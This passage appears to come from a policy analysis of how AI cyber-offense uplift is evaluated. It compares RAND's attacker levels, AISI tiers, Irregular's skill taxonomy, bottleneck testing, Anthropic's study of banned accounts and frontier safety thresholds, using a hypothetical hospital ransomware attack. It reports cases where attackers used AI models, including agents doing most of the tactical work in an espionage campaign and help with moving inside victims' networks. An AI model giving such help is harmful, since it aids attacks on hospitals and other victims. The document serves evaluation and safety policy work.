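The framework's published model scores are no longer current. An experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 challenges, including one of the 12 hard ones. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and on a larger scale. They also found that evaluators had paid too little attention to reconnaissance, avoiding detection, and keeping access.

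Choosing by bottleneck only partly avoids the question of who the attacker is, because the cost of a step depends on the attacker. A state, for example, may already have the zero-day that a gang would need to buy. An evaluator therefore still has to specify an attacker before calculating any savings. RAND's levels could help here, since the evaluator could look for bottlenecks separately at OC2, OC3 and OC4, and might find that each level calls for a different test.

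The framework also shares two limits with SaferAI's risk models. It favours attacks that seemed likely to benefit from AI, and it can miss attacks that have so far been too expensive for anyone to try.

In the hospital case, the bottleneck might be finding and disabling the backups without alerting the two security staff. The evaluator would time experienced people on that step, with and without the agent. But if the hospital can't restore its files and still refuses to pay, the bottleneck is the negotiation, and faster hacking won't bring in a ransom.

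### Sorting the skills

The 50 challenges in Google DeepMind's study came from Pattern Labs, the company now called Irregular. Irregular's chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, but the company does not use OC levels when it describes offensive ability. Its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis*, last updated in April 2025, sorts skills rather than ranking attackers.

It has five main groups of skills:

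- gathering information about a target
- developing malware and other tools
- using tools to carry out an attack
- staying hidden and hard to identify
- getting into systems through software flaws or by deceiving people

Irregular separates these skills from the "domain" where someone uses them. For example, finding a flaw in a website from the outside belongs to a different domain than finding one in an office computer after getting into the network. Other domains include mobile phones, industrial control systems and supply chains.

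This helps an evaluator notice what a test leaves out. A model may be excellent at gathering public information about a hospital but poor at working out which server holds the patient records once it is inside the hospital's network. Readers can't see that difference if a report gives only one score for "reconnaissance".

However, the analysis has no levels of ability. It includes questions such as how good someone is at finding flaws in code, but does not define "good". An evaluator could use AISI's tiers for this, for example by specifying practitioner-level reconnaissance inside an office network.

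Irregular's short list of "cyber-strengths", which it considers major advantages, is the closest match to RAND's higher levels. The list includes the ability to insert a backdoor into a widely used technical standard and access to internal information about Windows. These resemble the abilities that RAND associates with states. An ordinary ransomware group is unlikely to have any of them, so if the hospital group's agent provided one, that would be important even if the group still failed to get in.

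Irregular's list of skills deliberately excludes recruiting human agents and buying things on criminal markets. It also excludes planning and coordination because these aren't specific to cybersecurity, though the company says it monitors planning in its own tests. An evaluator who used the list as a complete description of an attacker would miss planning, which may be the most important ability when an AI agent carries out the attack.

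### What attackers actually ask for

Anthropic has better evidence than most about this, because it can see how people misuse its models. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score out of 100:

| Part of the score | Maximum | What it covers |
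|---|---|---|
| Threat | 35 | Intent, technical skill, intelligence about the attacker and attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 35 | How far the model could help, and whether the interface made it easy to automate an attack |
| Impact | 30 | Actual or possible harm |

Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. When the researchers removed skill from the risk score, they found a correlation of only 0.28 between skill and the remaining score, so skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in that score. The number of attack techniques an account used was an equally weak guide.

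The researchers found a stronger sign of risk in what people did with the model after breaking in. Only 54 accounts used it to help them move between machines in a victim's network, and their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. By contrast, 69% of accounts used the model to develop malware or other capabilities, so that use did little to distinguish the most dangerous ones.

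One account scored the maximum of 100. It belonged to the group behind the 2025 espionage campaign in which AI agents did most of the tactical work. The account used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but some low-risk accounts used more. The group was unusual because it had built a system that let the model carry out many stages of an attack in sequence.

This raises doubts about any scheme that relies mainly on human skill, including part of RAND's. But the study covers only people whom Anthropic caught and knew enough about to analyse, so it may miss very skilled attackers who hid their purpose. It also relies on Claude's grades of each person's skill, which were based on their prompts and use of tools. People already working inside a victim's network might have received higher impact scores for that reason, in which case the scoring method would partly explain the link between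 impact and moving between machines.

An account also isn't necessarily one attacker. The ten members of the hospital group might share one account or each use their own, and a risk score doesn't include how many people are in a group or how much money they have. Guru and colleagues' scores therefore can't be converted into OC levels.

Anthropic's data works better as a check on the attacker profile. If evaluators assume that an OC3 group uses AI only to write malware, the data suggests they should also include a group that uses it inside the victim's network. The share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33% to 56% between the two halves of the year, so a year-old attacker profile may already be too mild, though improved detection may explain some of the increase.

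This evidence comes after the misuse, so a developer can't produce it for a model that nobody else has used. The developer can only use evidence about earlier models to design the next test.

### Thresholds that leave out the middle

Developers describe attackers in their safety policies because they need to decide when a model requires more safeguards. According to the Frontier Model Forum, two types of cyber threshold have become common. One covers models that significantly help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the other covers AI systems that can carry out a complete attack without human intervention.

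The hospital group fits neither description well. Its members are already experienced, and they still direct the agent. Even if a trial with novices found no uplift and the agent failed to attack the simulated hospital alone, the group might still be much more dangerous with the agent than without it.

Microsoft's thresholds leave a similar gap. Its "High" level covers major help for attackers with low to medium skill, including attacks on critical infrastructure. Part of its "Critical" level covers well-resourced experts attacking "hardened" targets. Neither description covers an experienced gang attacking a poorly protected hospital, because the gang is too skilled for the "High" level and the hospital is not a hardened target.

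Some broader thresholds might cover the case. Anthropic's threshold, as the Forum recorded it in January 2026, includes the ability to "significantly enhance or automate sophisticated destructive cyber attacks" and does not name an attacker. OpenAI's "High" level includes removing bottlenecks that prevent cyber operations from growing. An agent that let the gang attack five hospitals at once could meet OpenAI's description.

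But broad wording gives the company more discretion. Suppose the agent raises the gang's chance of success from 30% to 40%. The Forum acknowledges that developers have no agreed definition of "significant" uplift, so two companies could reach opposite decisions from this result.

The twelve safety policies in Zhang's survey describe attackers very differently. Magic, an AI developer, gave the most detailed description, of someone with the skill of a talented computer science undergraduate who has three months and $1 million of computing. This attacker is also hard to place on RAND's scale, because it is one person with an OC3 budget. Google DeepMind referred to "well-resourced state actors" and OpenAI to "professional hackers", but neither term includes a budget or a number of people.

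Meta's April 2026 framework refers to finding something, presumably software flaws, that expert teams would need a month or more to find, and doing so at much lower cost or in less time. This comparison with human work is easier to test than "expert-level ability", although the result still depends on the size and quality of the team.

Zhang also found that the descriptions came mostly from companies that keep their weights private. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek, had largely not published any. Open-weight developers have more need for such descriptions, because they can't withdraw a released model if they turn out to have assumed the wrong attacker.

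Crossing a threshold is supposed to trigger safeguards, while an OC level or an AISI tier has no such consequence by itself. A developer could combine these schemes in a threshold such as "doubles the success rate of an OC3 outside group against a hospital with basic security". That would cover the case in the middle, and outsiders would know what result to look for.

### The hospital attack under each scheme

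| Scheme | How it describes the case | Assessment it would lead to |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's OC levels | An OC3 operation by an outside group | Teams of ten professionals attack a simulated hospital, with and without the agent |
| AISI's tiers | Technical steps at about practitioner level | The agent attempts practitioner and expert challenges alone |
| Zhang's six attributes | Skilled hackers who can build AI tools, with six weeks and $200,000 | A similar team trial, with AI skill, time and computing budget fixed in advance |
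| Google DeepMind's bottlenecks | An attack whose costliest step may be disabling the backups | Experienced people attempt that step, with and without the agent, while evaluators measure time and success |
| Irregular's skills | Reconnaissance, tool use and staying hidden inside an office network | A separate set of challenges for each skill |
| Anthropic's risk score | Accounts that use AI during a live intrusion | Investigators review past misuse, and evaluators use it to design a realistic test |
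| The two common thresholds | Neither a novice nor a fully autonomous attack | A trial with novices, and a test of the agent alone |

These assessments could easily give different results. The agent might solve 90% of the practitioner challenges and reduce the work on backups from five days to one, while the teams in the full trial do no better with it because the hospital's staff notice them. Each result could be correct, but an evaluator who ran only the cheapest test would conclude that the agent was a major help, and one who ran only the full trial might conclude it was useless.

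The full trial would also be very expensive, because ten teams in each group would require 200 experienced professionals for six weeks. A more practical assessment would keep "OC3, outside group" as its attacker and use Zhang's attributes to record the group's AI skill and budget. The evaluator could then use the bottleneck method to choose two or three steps, and recruit 20 professionals to attempt them with and without the agent.

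This smaller assessment would miss some of the ways that ten people help each other and would not include real negotiation, but it could still detect a useful change in the hardest steps. Repeating those steps on several simulated hospitals could also show whether the agent lets the same ten people attack more hospitals in six weeks.
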